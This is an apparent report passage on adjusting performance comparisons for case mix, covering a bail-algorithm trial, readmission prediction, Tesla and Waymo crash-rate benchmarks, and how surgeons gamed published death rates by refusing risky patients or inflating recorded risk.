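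The bail trial shows that randomisation is possible even where the law requires a person to decide. The researchers randomised only whether the judge saw the algorithm's recommendation. The judge still made every decision, so nobody was released at random, which would have been unacceptable. The design depends on the recommendation affecting people only through the judge's decision. It would fail if, for example, the judge told people that an algorithm had rated them dangerous and this changed how they behaved.

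### When the advice changes the outcome

Many AI systems predict events that people then try to prevent, so a successful warning can look like a false alarm. This problem does not arise when an AI looks for a tumour on a scan, because its answer does not change what the scan shows. Suppose a model flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would otherwise return to hospital within a month. Nurses phone all 100 and prevent 15 of the readmissions. The records then show that 25 of the flagged patients returned, although the model was right about 40 of them.

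Excluding the patients who were called does not help if the hospital calls everyone above a fixed score, because no high-risk patients would remain. Chen and colleagues consider pausing the calls, which would give an unbiased measurement, but the hospital would have to find other work for the team that makes them. They prefer a randomised trial, in which the team makes as many calls as before but to patients chosen at random. The patients who were not called can then be used to measure how well the model predicts readmission when nobody intervenes.

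Such a trial normally uses only the data from patients who weren't called, which leaves out half or more of it. Averaging the model's scores in the two groups would use all the data, but it can favour the wrong model. If one model is better than another at finding patients whom a call would keep out of hospital, the calls will prevent many of the admissions it warned about, and those warnings will look like mistakes. The hospital could then reject it in favour of a model that flags people whom calls can't help.

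Chen and colleagues propose reweighting the called patients so that they resemble a group that nobody had called. They derive one set of weights from a model, fitted to the uncalled patients, that predicts who would be readmitted without a call. They derive another from an estimate of how much a call helps each kind of patient. They then average the two results and combine that average with the score from the uncalled patients. In tests on artificial and real data, the method picked the better prediction model more reliably than using the uncalled patients alone. It needs good estimates of risk and of the calls' effect, which are hard to get from a small trial.

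Their real data included a trial of 1,518 patients at Michigan Medicine. This university hospital system already made such calls and wanted to know whether a newer model predicted readmission better than its existing index. The university's ethics board classed the trial as quality improvement, exempt from the rules for research on human subjects, and waived patients' consent because the trial only randomised a service the hospital already provided. A clinic that withheld advice its doctors had asked for might not get the same exemption.

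## Automated driving: crash rates adjusted for where and when cars drive

Methods for adjusting an AI's results for case mix are most developed in road safety. Police record crashes, governments estimate how many miles people drive on each type of road, and cars can log where they have been. An analyst can therefore treat a mile as a case, a crash as an error and a type of road as a stratum.

Unlike systems that receive only the hard cases, driver assistance gets mostly easy ones. People mostly switch it on for long stretches of freeway, where crashes are rarer, and drive without it in town.

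### How a 43% advantage became 10%

Tesla's Autopilot steers, brakes and accelerates, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data* (Goodall, 2023) examined Tesla's quarterly safety reports from July 2018 to March 2021. On average, the cars had 43% fewer crashes per mile on Autopilot than when people drove them with only active safety features, such as automatic emergency braking.

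Tesla did not break down its crashes by type of road, so Goodall used data from two other studies. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed 28 cars, 25 of them Teslas with Autopilot. Roads with a speed limit of at least 55 miles per hour, which Goodall treated as freeways, made up 93% of the miles on Autopilot but 30% of the miles people drove themselves. A national study recorded 3,500 people driving their own cars between 2012 and 2014. They crashed 2.01 times as often per mile on other roads as on freeways.

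In the first quarter of 2021, cars on Autopilot had 23.9 crashes per 100 million miles. If *f* is their crash rate on freeways, and the rate on other roads is 2.01 times as high, then

(0.93 × *f*) + (0.07 × 2.01 × *f*) = 23.9

This gives Autopilot 22.3 crashes per 100 million miles on freeways and 44.9 elsewhere. In the national study, 28% of driving was on freeways. With that mix of roads, Autopilot's rate would be (0.28 × 22.3) + (0.72 × 44.9) = 38.6. The same calculation barely changes the rate for manual driving, from 48.8 to 49.5, because its mix of roads was already close to the national one. Autopilot's advantage that quarter therefore shrinks from 51% to 22%. Across all 11 quarters, the average advantage falls from 43% to 10%, and in two of them Autopilot did worse than manual driving.

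Goodall also adjusted for age, using a survey of 424 Tesla owners. Fewer than 1% were under 25, compared with 12% of American drivers, and nearly half were between 55 and 74. Adjusting to the national age mix raised the reported crash rates by about 11%. The survey covered owners in general, so the adjustment raised the Autopilot and manual driving rates by the same percentage and did not change the comparison between them. It would matter in a comparison with other cars, but Goodall could not make one because it was unclear how severe a crash had to be for Tesla to count it.

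The 10% figure depends heavily on the ratio of 2.01, which Goodall had to assume was the same for Autopilot as for people. If crashes were 2.3 times as frequent off freeways, Autopilot's advantage would disappear. Tesla's 2025 figures for manual driving, which use different road definitions, imply a ratio of 3.5. But Tesla counted crashes in which an airbag or similar restraint went off, and in the national study airbag crashes were slightly more common on freeways. That study's airbag ratio, which comes from only about nine crashes, would leave Autopilot with a 47% advantage. Goodall's analysis is good evidence that road type could explain most of the claimed benefit, but the 10% estimate of what remains is weakly supported.

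### Tesla's figures for supervised self-driving

Tesla now publishes much more detail. Its newer system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, also handles city streets, junctions and roundabouts, though the driver must still supervise. Tesla's *Article 39*, a 2026 dashboard of evidence, is named after the European rule under which the company is seeking approval. It divides collisions by road type, period and whether FSD or a person was driving. For manual driving, it also separates cars with active safety features from older Teslas without them.

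The table compares FSD with manual driving in cars that have those features. It covers North America from January to October 2025 and counts major collisions, in which an airbag or other single-use restraint went off. Arterial roads are main through roads, and urban collectors are the busier streets within towns.

| | Share of manual miles | Share of FSD miles | Manual collisions per million miles | FSD collisions per million miles | Difference |
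|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 46% | 63% | 0.21 | 0.12 | −45% |
| Arterial | 10% | 11% | 0.46 | 0.14 | −69% |
| Urban collector | 33% | 22% | 0.76 | 0.38 | −50% |
| Local access | 11% | 4% | 1.00 | 0.60 | −40% |
| All roads | 100% | 100% | 0.51 | 0.20 | −61% |

If FSD had driven the same mix of roads as people, its crash rate would have been 0.26, which is 48% below the human rate, rather than 61% below. Road type explains less of the gap than it did for Autopilot, partly because drivers now use the system for many more miles in towns.

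FSD's overall rate was 0.20 in 2025, down from 0.25 in the same months of 2024, even though the highway share of its miles dropped from 68% to 63%. By Kitagawa's formula, the shift to harder roads raised the rate by 0.02 and lower rates within road types reduced it by 0.07, so the overall fall of 0.05 slightly understates the improvement. But FSD had only 106 major collisions in the 2024 data, and the fall was statistically significant on only one type of road, urban collectors.

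Tesla says it cannot control across its fleet for traffic density, weather, road surface, time of day, lighting, or the complexity of the situation, such as construction zones or merging in heavy traffic. It acknowledges that these conditions may influence when drivers use FSD, and says its results are not "causal estimates from a randomized experiment". Tests on fixed routes in six European cities record the weather and time of day, but they are much smaller than the fleet data.

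Such conditions could explain the whole 48% only if manually driven miles were nearly twice as dangerous as FSD miles on the same type of road. That is a large difference, but other factors could contribute to it. For instance, the FSD figures include only cars with recent Tesla hardware, while Tesla's definition of the manual group has no such limit and may include older cars.

The road categories may also be too broad. In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, Koopman, who writes on the safety of automated vehicles, criticised an earlier Tesla report from November 2025 for not making clear what counted as a highway. Koopman points out that fatality rates on some state highways are five or more times those on interstates. If people used FSD mainly on interstates and drove themselves on rural state routes, putting both kinds of road in one category would make FSD look much safer than it is.

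The 2026 dashboard partly addresses this problem by defining highways as limited-access roads and counting other main roads as arterials. But arterials may now be the category that mixes different kinds of road, and FSD has its largest advantage there. Drivers who used FSD on wide, divided arterials and took over on narrow ones would produce some of that advantage.

Koopman also expects FSD to get the easier miles within any type of road. For example, it reportedly switches off in sun glare, which is dangerous for human drivers too. The most violent crashes can destroy the equipment that reports them to Tesla, but this affects manual driving as well, so it matters more for comparisons with police records than for those in the table. Koopman concludes that a fair comparison might or might not show FSD to be more dangerous than manual driving. The 2026 figures make it less likely that FSD is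 more dangerous, because they compare similar cars on four types of road, but they don't rule it out.

### Crashes just after a handover

If a driver grabs the wheel a second before impact, the crash should not count as a failure of manual driving. Tesla counts a collision against FSD if the system was active at any point in the five seconds before impact. Koopman argues that five seconds is too short, because people can take much longer to respond to an unexpected danger, and notes that federal crash reporting uses 30 seconds. At 60 miles per hour, a car travels about 150 yards in five seconds and half a mile in 30.

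No fixed period after a handover suits every case. If a driver takes over to leave the freeway and hits a car at the traffic lights 20 seconds later, the mistake was probably the driver's. But when a driver takes over because the car is heading for a blocked lane, a crash even ten seconds later still results from the system's mistake. A crash should count against the system if the danger already existed when the system handed over control, or if it gave the driver too little time to understand the situation.

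In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, applied a rule of this kind to self-driving vehicles. They read the written account of each incident and counted a crash against the automation if a human supervisor had taken over only to avoid an imminent collision. They excluded the crash if the person had been driving for longer.

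Reading every account is slow, so a carmaker with thousands of crashes could instead publish its results for both five and 30 seconds. Tesla counted 382 major collisions over FSD's miles in the table, compared with about 752 expected at manual drivers' rates. FSD's advantage would disappear if another 370 or so had happened between five and 30 seconds after it was last active. That seems unlikely, because it would nearly double the count, but the 30-second figure would show whether it happened. The 30-second results should also include the miles driven during the extra seconds.

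Another option is to compare whole trips, counting every crash on trips where the driver used the system at all, whether or not it was on at the time. This measures how safe the car and driver are together, which is what matters to everyone else on the road. But it can't show which of them needs to improve, and people may still choose to use the system on easier trips.

The same reasoning applies to the customer-service chats at Alibaba. If the AI frustrates a customer who is still unhappy after a person takes over, the result should count partly against the AI. Counting it only against the person would make the AI look better for handing off the chat.

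### Waymo's human benchmarks

Waymo's robotaxis have no human driver to take over on difficult stretches. But the company still chooses which cities and roads they use, so a fair comparison needs crash rates for human drivers in the same places.

Waymo calculates crash rates for human drivers from police records and official mileage estimates for the areas where it operates. It includes only passenger vehicles and the types of road its cars use, excluding freeways. Because some parts of a city are more dangerous than others, it gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It also raises the human rate for injury crashes, since an estimated 32% of them are not reported to the police, whereas Waymo has to report its own.

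By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. They were involved in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the human benchmark of 3.77. This comparison is a form of indirect standardisation. At the benchmark rate, human drivers would be expected to have about 1,023 injury crashes over the same distance, and Waymo had about 182, a ratio of 0.18. Crashes in which an airbag went off were also 82% less frequent, with no correction for unreported human crashes.

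The benchmark varies much more between cities than Waymo's rate does. The benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, while Waymo's rates are 0.67 and 0.56. If Waymo had used the Phoenix benchmark in San Francisco, its cars would have appeared 66% safer than human drivers instead of 90%.

Freeways need their own benchmarks, which Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues at Waymo added in *From Stoplights to On-Ramps* (2025). They used road names and map coordinates to sort police-reported crashes into those on freeways and those on surface streets, their term for all other roads. They counted only passenger vehicles in traffic, leaving out parked cars, motorcycles and heavy trucks. Human drivers' injury crash rates were 1.7 to 2.8 times as high on surface streets as on freeways in the same area. Freeway rates also differed between areas, and Atlanta's was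 about 3.5 times Phoenix's.

Suppose people have one injury crash per million miles on freeways and two on surface streets, and drive equally far on each. Their average over all roads is 1.5. If an analyst compared robotaxis with that average on both types of road, a robotaxi that drove exactly as well as people would look a third safer than them on freeways and a third more dangerous on surface streets.

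The freeway benchmarks do not adjust for traffic density, weather or drivers' ages. Fatal crashes are also too rare to compare for now. Scanlon and colleagues estimate that a system that cut fatal freeway crashes by 75% would need to drive 0.7 to 1.9 billion freeway miles to show it, at least twice the total distance Waymo's cars have driven without a human driver.

### An independent check

Waymo chose the methods behind its own figures, so the IIHS study is a useful check. Teoh and colleagues took reports of self-driving vehicle crashes from a federal database for July 2021 to December 2024. After removing duplicates and incidents that didn't qualify, they had 736 crashes involving several companies' vehicles. Many were too minor for a person to have reported, so the researchers judged from each account whether a reasonable driver would have called the police. They thought a call was at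 least possible in 22% of cases.

On this basis, Waymo's driverless cars had 64 crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles, which is 68% lower than the rate of 4.06 for human drivers in the same metropolitan areas. The injury crash rate was 81% lower, almost the same as Waymo's own figure, although the IIHS researchers did not adjust for unreported human crashes.

The 68% comes from pooling four cities, but Waymo and human drivers divided their miles between those cities differently. Applying each city's human crash rate to Waymo's miles there gives about 192 expected crashes. Waymo had 64, which is 67% fewer, so the pooling made almost no difference.

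Results for individual cities varied more. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo had 76% fewer crashes than human drivers in Phoenix, 71% fewer in Los Angeles and 35% fewer in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was 3% higher, but that figure is based on only two Waymo crashes.

In San Francisco, Waymo's measured safety advantage depends heavily on the human benchmark. IIHS researchers put the human rate of injury crashes there at 1.27 per million miles. Correcting for unreported crashes would raise it to about 1.9, still far below Waymo's estimate of 6.71 for human drivers. Much of the remaining difference probably comes from geography, because the IIHS area includes Oakland and other places where Waymo's cars did not drive, while Waymo gives extra weight to the streets its cars use most. Against a benchmark of 1.9, Waymo's current crash rate in San Francisco would be 64% lower than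 the human rate instead of 90% lower. That is still a large advantage, but a buyer or regulator should not put too much weight on the exact percentage.

Comparing rates of injury crashes also favours robotaxis because many travel empty, so fewer people can be hurt. Nearly half of Waymo's cars in the IIHS sample of crashes had nobody inside. Fewer injuries are a benefit, but the part of the reduction due to empty cars does not come from better driving.

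The IIHS researchers also depended on Waymo for its mileage. No national rule requires companies to report how far their self-driving vehicles travel, and only Waymo published enough for the researchers to calculate a crash rate. They had crash reports from Cruise, which stopped driverless operations in October 2023, but could not tell whether its cars crashed more or less often than human drivers. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, says Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale".

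The gap between Waymo's 82% and the 48% for Tesla's FSD does not show that Waymo's system is better by that margin. The Tesla figure compares FSD with people driving modern Teslas, whereas Waymo's benchmark includes cars of all ages. FSD also has a person supervising it, and Tesla counts a narrower set of crashes.

### When freeway driving stops

Waymo's mix of roads changed abruptly in November 2026, when it stopped offering freeway rides in all five markets where it had them. ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026) reports that the state had banned the company's driverless cars from freeways after three of them drove into a construction zone and another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that this was the second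 time in 2026 that safety problems had led the company to halt freeway rides in California.

Waymo's overall crash rate could rise if its cars stopped using freeways, even if they drove no worse on any road. Suppose they had 0.4 injury crashes per million miles on freeways and 0.8 on surface streets, and drove a fifth of their miles on freeways. Their overall rate would be 0.72. Without freeway driving, it would rise 11%, to 0.80, and anyone following only the overall rate could conclude that the cars were driving worse. A separate benchmark for each type of road would prevent this mistake, because the expected crash rate would rise too.

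Figures for surface streets alone may also shift. A passenger who would have taken the freeway across Los Angeles may now ride along main roads instead, or not use Waymo at all. The company's adjustment for where its cars drive should account for some of this shift, but not for changes in when they drive or the traffic they meet.

While the suspension lasts, Waymo will gather no new evidence about how its driverless cars perform with passengers on freeways. It is still testing there with specialists behind the wheel, but those miles are not comparable because a person can step in. The software will probably have changed by the time the service returns, so analysts will have to judge it mostly on new freeway miles. In the meantime, readers need to see which roads the cars cover alongside the crash rate, because a company can improve its record relative to human drivers by withdrawing from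 the roads where it does badly, even if its driving is no better.

Crash rates would not have revealed the problem that led to the ban. Waymo says the recent construction-zone incidents involved no collisions or injuries, so they would not add to its crash count. California's regulator still called the freeway operations an "imminent hazard" because workers and equipment were in the zones the cars had entered. Adjusting for case mix cannot account for dangerous errors that the outcome measure leaves out.

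### What an AI adviser lacks

Adjustment works fairly well for driving because someone other than the company operating the cars records most of the data it requires. A serious crash leaves a damaged car, often a police report and sometimes an injured person. Wrong advice from an AI may leave no evidence that it was wrong. A clinic can eventually learn about some missed diagnoses, but a business that follows an AI's advice may never know what would have happened if it had ignored that advice.

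Official mileage estimates cover people's driving as well as the AI's, and they break it down by road type. An AI developer can count the questions it receives, but it usually can't count the similar cases that people settled without asking. Without that count, there is no human error rate to compare with the AI's. The clinic in the earlier examples could provide one because it records every patient, but few users of a general chatbot list the problems they solved alone.

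Driving researchers also broadly agree on what to count. It is clear whether an airbag went off, wherever the crash happened, whereas two experts may disagree about whether a legal memo contains a serious mistake. Agreement is still incomplete, even in driving. Scanlon and colleagues recommend against using all police-reported crashes to judge safety, because reporting rules and habits differ between places.

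In other respects an AI adviser is easier to assess than an automated car. Serious crashes are so rare that researchers need millions of miles of driving to compare two drivers, but they can learn a lot from a few hundred cases about an adviser that is wrong on 5% or more of them. A person and an AI can also answer the same written case, whereas two drivers never face exactly the same traffic. An organisation that records its cases and has someone check a random sample can therefore make a more direct comparison than any of these driving studies.

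## What happened when surgeons' adjusted death rates were published

Adjusting for case mix is harder when the people being scored choose their own cases and care about the score. New York and Pennsylvania have published heart surgeons' adjusted death rates since the early 1990s, and researchers still disagree about how this has changed which patients surgeons accept.

From 1986 the American federal government published hospitals' death rates, and hospitals complained that the figures did not adjust properly for how ill their patients were. *Risk Aversion and Public Reporting. Part 1* (Shahian, Jacobs and colleagues, 2017) describes how New York's health commissioner was worried about high death rates at some hospitals after coronary bypass surgery, in which a surgeon grafts a blood vessel around a blockage in one of the heart's arteries. The state tried to improve on the federal figures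 by setting up a register of clinical details about each patient and using it to adjust the rates.

New York released hospitals' adjusted death rates in December 1990. According to Mount Sinai, a New York hospital, the state first gave them to the *New York Times* with the hospitals identified only by number, and named the hospitals a day later. Figures for individual surgeons came out after a freedom-of-information lawsuit, in 1991 or 1992 depending on the account. Pennsylvania published figures for hospitals and surgeons in November 1992.

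New York compares a surgeon's actual deaths with the number expected for similar patients, which is a form of indirect standardisation. *Association Between Cardiac Surgeons’ Number of Years in Practice and Surgical Outcomes*, which used the state's figures for 2014 to 2016, says the model used to predict expected deaths accounts for patients' demographics and other illnesses. A death counts if it happens within 30 days of the operation or before the patient leaves hospital, whichever is longer.

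### Why a surgeon might still refuse a patient

In principle, adjustment protects surgeons who accept very sick patients, because each such patient raises the surgeon's expected number of deaths. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2002) explains why surgeons may still refuse them.

Suppose a surgeon operates on 100 patients in a year. The model predicts 2.5 deaths and two patients die, so the ratio of actual to expected deaths is 0.80. Another patient then arrives with a predicted risk of 20%, which would raise the expected deaths to 2.7. If the patient survives, the ratio falls to 0.74, and if the patient dies, it rises to 1.11. The probability-weighted average is 0.81, so the adjustment is almost fair on average. But the surgeon has a one-in-five chance of going from better than expected to worse than expected because of a single patient. For a surgeon with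 ten times as many patients and the same starting ratio, the ratio would rise only to 0.83 if the patient died.

Surgeons can also see risks that the model omits. A register may record that a patient has diabetes but not how severe it is. If the surgeon in the example can tell that the patient's real risk is 40%, the average ratio after accepting the patient is 0.89. Refusing this patient, and accepting others who are healthier than their records suggest, would improve the surgeon's score without making the surgeon more skilled.

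Weaker surgeons have a further reason to avoid sick patients if skill matters most in difficult operations. Suppose a good surgeon loses 1% of low-risk patients and 10% of high-risk ones, while a weaker surgeon loses 1.2% and 20%. The expected difference is a fifth of a death over 100 low-risk operations, which is too small to detect, but ten deaths over 100 high-risk operations. The weaker surgeon can therefore appear as good as the others by taking only low-risk patients. The patients who are turned away may even benefit, if a better surgeon accepts them.

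### Comparing New York and Pennsylvania with other states

Dranove and colleagues studied the effects of publication using the records of older Americans covered by Medicare, the federal insurance programme, from 1987 to 1994. They compared changes in New York and Pennsylvania with changes in the other states over the same period.

The researchers studied heart attack patients as well as bypass patients because surgeons choose whom to operate on but have no say in who has a heart attack. Nearly everyone who survives the first hours of a heart attack goes to hospital. If bypass patients became healthier in the two states while heart attack patients did not, selection by surgeons is a likely cause. The researchers measured illness by what Medicare and the patient had paid for hospital stays in the year before admission.

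| | 1990 | 1994 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack patients, New York and Pennsylvania | $3,110 | $3,373 | +8.5% |
| Heart attack patients, other states | $2,660 | $2,910 | +9.4% |
| Bypass patients, New York and Pennsylvania | $4,850 | $4,511 | −7.0% |
| Bypass patients, other states | $3,657 | $3,660 | +0.1% |

After allowing for differences between hospitals, Dranove and colleagues estimated that because death rates were published, the patients who had bypass surgery were 4% to 5% less ill as measured by spending, and 2% to 5% less ill as measured by days in hospital.

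The change varied by hospital. At teaching hospitals, which the researchers considered better on average, bypass patients were about as ill as before publication, while heart attack patients were sicker. Publication therefore seems to have matched patients to hospitals better, with more of the sickest going where staff were best able to treat them.

The treatment of heart attack patients also changed. Their chance of having bypass surgery within a year rose by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points, from about 13%, and the whole increase was among patients who had not been in hospital the year before. Their chance of having angioplasty, in which a doctor reopens the artery with a balloon instead of operating, fell by 1.2 to 1.7 points, from about 12%, among both sicker and healthier patients. Fewer patients had either treatment within a day of arriving.

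The sicker patients, those who had been in hospital the year before their heart attack, did worse. Their readmissions for heart failure rose by about 2.3 percentage points, from 9.4%, and their repeat heart attacks rose by 0.5 points, from 5.5%. Their death rate also rose by 0.8 points in one version of the analysis, but in another the change was not statistically significant. Healthier patients had more operations but no measurable benefit. Hospital spending rose for both groups, although the increase was not statistically significant when the researchers compared the two states only with neighbouring ones.

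Dranove and colleagues also repeated the analysis on bypass patients alone, as earlier researchers had done. The death rate within a year of the operation then appeared to fall by about 1 percentage point. Publication was a success by that measure, which leaves out everyone whom surgeons had refused to operate on.

There are good reasons to doubt the size of the harm. With all other states as the comparison, the sicker patients had about as many bypass operations as before and 1.5 to 1.7 points fewer angioplasties. Even if every missing angioplasty had led to a readmission for heart failure, that would not account for a rise of 2.3 points. The researchers suggest that delays and other changes in care, which they could not observe, caused some of the harm. When they allowed the two states to have their own long-term trend, the differences in treatment disappeared but the differences in patients'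 health remained, which makes the health differences harder to attribute to treatment.

Shahian and colleagues call the study's measure of illness, past hospital bills, idiosyncratic, and it is certainly a crude guide to the risk of heart surgery. Its one advantage over clinical records is that a surgeon can't raise it by writing fuller notes. The study also covers at most four years of publication, and it cautions that the long-run effects could be better.

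### What surgeons told researchers

Surgeons have said that publishing death rates affects whom they treat. *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery* (Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of New York heart surgeons about two patients whose operations were equally risky. One needed bypass surgery, and the other had an aortic dissection, a tear in the body's main artery. The state published death rates only for bypass surgery, and 66% of the surgeons said they would be less likely to operate on the bypass patient.

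Shahian and colleagues' source appears to be a 1997 survey that Burack (1999) reported in *Public reporting of surgical mortality*. All 150 heart surgeons in the state received it, and 104 replied. Burack's abstract says that 62% of respondents had refused at least one high-risk bypass patient in the past year, primarily because of public reporting. Shahian and colleagues give the figure as 67%. The abstract also says that high-risk bypass patients were significantly more likely than dissection patients to go without surgery.

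Publication may not be the only reason surgeons treated the two kinds of patient differently. A dissection of this kind usually kills the patient unless someone operates, whereas a bypass patient can often have an angioplasty or take medicines instead. A surgeon might therefore reasonably be more willing to take the dissection patient even if no death rates were published. Also, 70% of respondents said their practice had not changed, so many of the refusals may have been rare exceptions. Surgeons who disliked publication had a reason to overstate its harm, though admitting that they had turned away a sick patient would make them look bad.

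Refusals were more common among surgeons with fewer than 100 cases a year and those with less than ten years in practice. This fits the fact that one death raises a surgeon's death rate more when the caseload is small. The pattern may also mean that some of the refused patients ended up with more experienced surgeons.

Shahian and colleagues describe another survey, in Pennsylvania, in which 63% of heart surgeons said they were less willing to operate on high-risk patients, and 59% of cardiologists said it had become harder to find a surgeon for them. In Britain, 30% of 115 specialists said they had recommended treatment without surgery to protect their ratings, according to *One in Three Heart Surgeons Refuse Difficult Operations*.

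In a later survey of New York doctors who perform angioplasty, 79% said the published figures influenced whether they offered it to high-risk patients. *Some Doctors Avoid Heart Procedure for Risky Patients* (HealthDay) quotes a state health official who replied that these doctors had simply avoided procedures that were too dangerous. Some probably had, but the doctors were answering a question about the influence of the published figures, and publishing them doesn't change how dangerous the procedure is for a patient.

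### Recording more illness

A surgeon can also improve an adjusted score by making the patients look sicker on paper. New York's own figures suggest how much this could matter. Campanella, Vukovic and colleagues (2016), in *The impact of Public Reporting on clinical outcomes*, report that the state's actual death rate after bypass surgery fell from 3.52% in 1989 to 2.78% in 1992, a drop of 21%. The adjusted rate fell from 4.17% to 2.45%, a drop of 41%. The adjusted rate is proportional to actual deaths divided by expected deaths, so the change in expected deaths must have been

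(2.78 / 3.52) ÷ (2.45 / 4.17) = 1.34

The average patient's recorded risk of dying rose by about a third in only three years, and this rise accounts for about half of the celebrated 41% fall in the adjusted death rate.

Some of the increase was real. Among New York's Medicare bypass patients, the share over 80 rose from 7% in 1987 to 11% in 1992, and age is hard to exaggerate. But when Burack asked surgeons what most needed improvement in the reporting system, the most common answer, given by 40%, was gaming with risk factors. Some wrong entries were mistakes, since 45% of the surgeons picked the wrong definition of chronic lung disease. Either way, the result is a version of the constant risk fallacy, because when surgeons apply the label "chronic lung disease" more freely, the patients who have it are at lower risk on average.

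*UK Trainee Cardiothoracic Surgeons' Perceptions of Public Outcome Reporting in Surgery* (Ganeshan and Baburi, 2021) describes how a surgeon can raise recorded risk without writing anything false. One trainee explained that if you test every patient's lungs, you will occasionally find someone with poor lung function. Another said that a surgeon with several readings of the blood pressure in a patient's lungs could choose the highest. Only 44 of the 257 trainees replied to the survey, and 45% of those thought that surgeons overstated risk. Thorough testing is good for patients, but it also gives a careful surgeon a higher expected death rate than a less careful one with identical patients.

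English hospitals have had a similar opportunity to lower their standard mortality ratios by coding more patients as receiving palliative care, which aims to relieve suffering rather than cure. The model used to calculate the ratio predicts many more deaths among patients with this code. Suppose a hospital has 1,100 deaths where the model predicts 1,000, for a ratio of 110. If staff add the code to 200 patients and each patient's predicted risk rises from 30% to 80%, the expected deaths rise by 100 and the ratio drops to 100.

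In *Using a National Representative Sample to Evaluate the Integrity*, Qiu, Freundlich and colleagues (2019) note that the percentage of deaths recorded under palliative care in the UK rose drastically between 2006 and 2013. They treat this as an abuse of the data. The rise alone doesn't prove abuse, because hospitals may also have given more palliative care or recorded it more fully. But an analyst who sees a hospital's mortality ratio fall in such a period would have to recalculate it without the palliative care code before crediting the hospital with better care.

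Qiu and colleagues looked for another trick, keeping dying patients on life support until the 30-day period for counting deaths has passed. They examined 1.7 million surgical admissions to 158 American hospitals and found no significant rise in deaths between days 31 and 35 at any of them. The data covered only deaths in hospital, and a small shift at one hospital would have been hard to detect. New York's rule makes the trick useless for patients who stay in hospital, because it counts their deaths however late they occur.

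### Whether publication saved lives

Better surgery or a shift towards operating on healthier patients could explain why fewer patients died, but fuller records can't. There is some evidence for better surgery. Campanella and colleagues cite a comparison of Medicare bypass patients, which found that unadjusted deaths within 30 days fell by 33% in New York and 19% nationwide between 1987 and 1992.

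They also combined ten studies of public reporting in various areas of medicine and found that it was associated with a 15% lower risk of death (95% confidence interval 8% to 21%), but the studies' results varied widely. About half of the 27 studies in their wider review compared the same hospitals before and after publication, and death rates were falling in many places anyway. In Cleveland, where hospitals published death rates for several conditions, one research group found improvements after publication, but another found that deaths had fallen no faster than in the rest of Ohio.

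Ontario's experience suggests that surgeons can learn from their results even when those results aren't published. The province first gave hospitals confidential reports on their bypass surgery, and the adjusted death rate fell by 29% from its level before any reporting. The rate didn't fall further when the province later made the reports public. The confidential reports may already have prompted the easiest improvements, so this doesn't show that publication is useless.

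In New York, the hospitals with the highest death rates improved most. The adjusted death rate in the worst of three groups of hospitals fell from 7.12% to 2.77% in the first four years. Some of this improvement would have happened without any reform, because hospitals at the bottom of a ranking are usually there partly through bad luck, which tends not to last.

The departure of poor surgeons may have helped too. *The predictive accuracy of the New York State coronary artery bypass surgery …* (2006), a study of the state's published ratings, found that surgeons with the highest death rates were much more likely than others to retire or leave practice after each report. Patients who picked a hospital or surgeon from the top of the latest report were about half as likely to die as those who picked from the bottom quarter. The ratings were therefore useful, but good results did not bring more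 patients.

Cutler and other economists found that between 1991 and 1999, New York hospitals that the state had identified as poor performers lost relatively healthy patients to their competitors, and the poor performers' adjusted death rates later improved. If only the healthier patients leave, a hospital's remaining patients are sicker on average, which is the opposite of what happens when surgeons refuse sick patients. If both happen at once, the statewide average would show little change.

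### Disputes over avoidance

An early study suggested that New York surgeons were sending risky patients elsewhere. The Cleveland Clinic in Ohio received an average of 61 bypass patients a year from New York between 1980 and 1988, and 96 a year between 1989 and 1993. The New York patients in the later period had a higher expected death rate than the clinic's patients from anywhere else.

Shahian and colleagues set out the objections. New York published nothing until the end of 1990, so the "after" period began too early. The 482 patients who went to Cleveland in those years were only 0.65% of New York's bypass patients. The share of New York's Medicare patients who left the state for bypass surgery also fell, from between 12.5% and 14.3% before publication to 11.3% in 1992.

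Defenders of New York's system also cite a 73% rise between 1990 and 1992 in the number of bypass patients with a predicted risk above 7.5%, but the predicted risk comes from the same records that surgeons had an incentive to inflate, which weakens this evidence. The same doubt applies to north-west England, where the expected death rate after bypass surgery rose from 3.0% to 3.5% during a period in which publication began. In California the average expected risk barely changed between 2003 and 2006, but avoidance of high-risk patients and fuller recording could have offset each other.

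Vallance, Fearnhead and colleagues (2018) avoided part of this problem in *Effect of public reporting of surgeons’ outcomes on patient selection*, a study of bowel cancer surgery in England. They started with all 111,431 patients diagnosed over four years, not only those who had surgery. If surgeons had begun to refuse more patients, the share who had operations should have fallen. Hawkes (2018) reports in *Reporting bowel surgeons’ death rates did not lead to “gaming”* that the researchers found no evidence that the share having planned major surgery had changed, or that surgeons were exaggerating how ill their patients were. Death rates fell substantially.

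This is good evidence that publication need not make surgeons turn patients away. The study does not establish what caused the fall in deaths, because it compared periods before and after publication. According to LSHTM (the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine), the researchers acknowledge that the quality of the data may have changed between those periods. Bowel surgeons may also be less able to refuse patients than other surgeons, since there is often no good alternative to removing the tumour.

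Avoidance of high-risk patients is much better documented in angioplasty. Shahian and colleagues describe a study of four Massachusetts hospitals that the state had singled out for high death rates. After the state did so, the predicted risk of their angioplasty patients fell by 18% relative to other hospitals, which suggests that doctors there became more cautious.

Another study compared heart attack patients in New York and Massachusetts with those in six nearby states that did not publish results. In the two reporting states, the odds of having an angioplasty were 19% lower. Patients who had one were less likely to die than similar patients elsewhere, but the odds of death for all heart attack patients were 21% higher. A published angioplasty death rate would have reflected the first difference and missed the second. The increased risk of death is less certain than the lower use of angioplasty,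 though, because a larger group of states showed a similar shortage of angioplasties but no difference in overall deaths from heart attacks.

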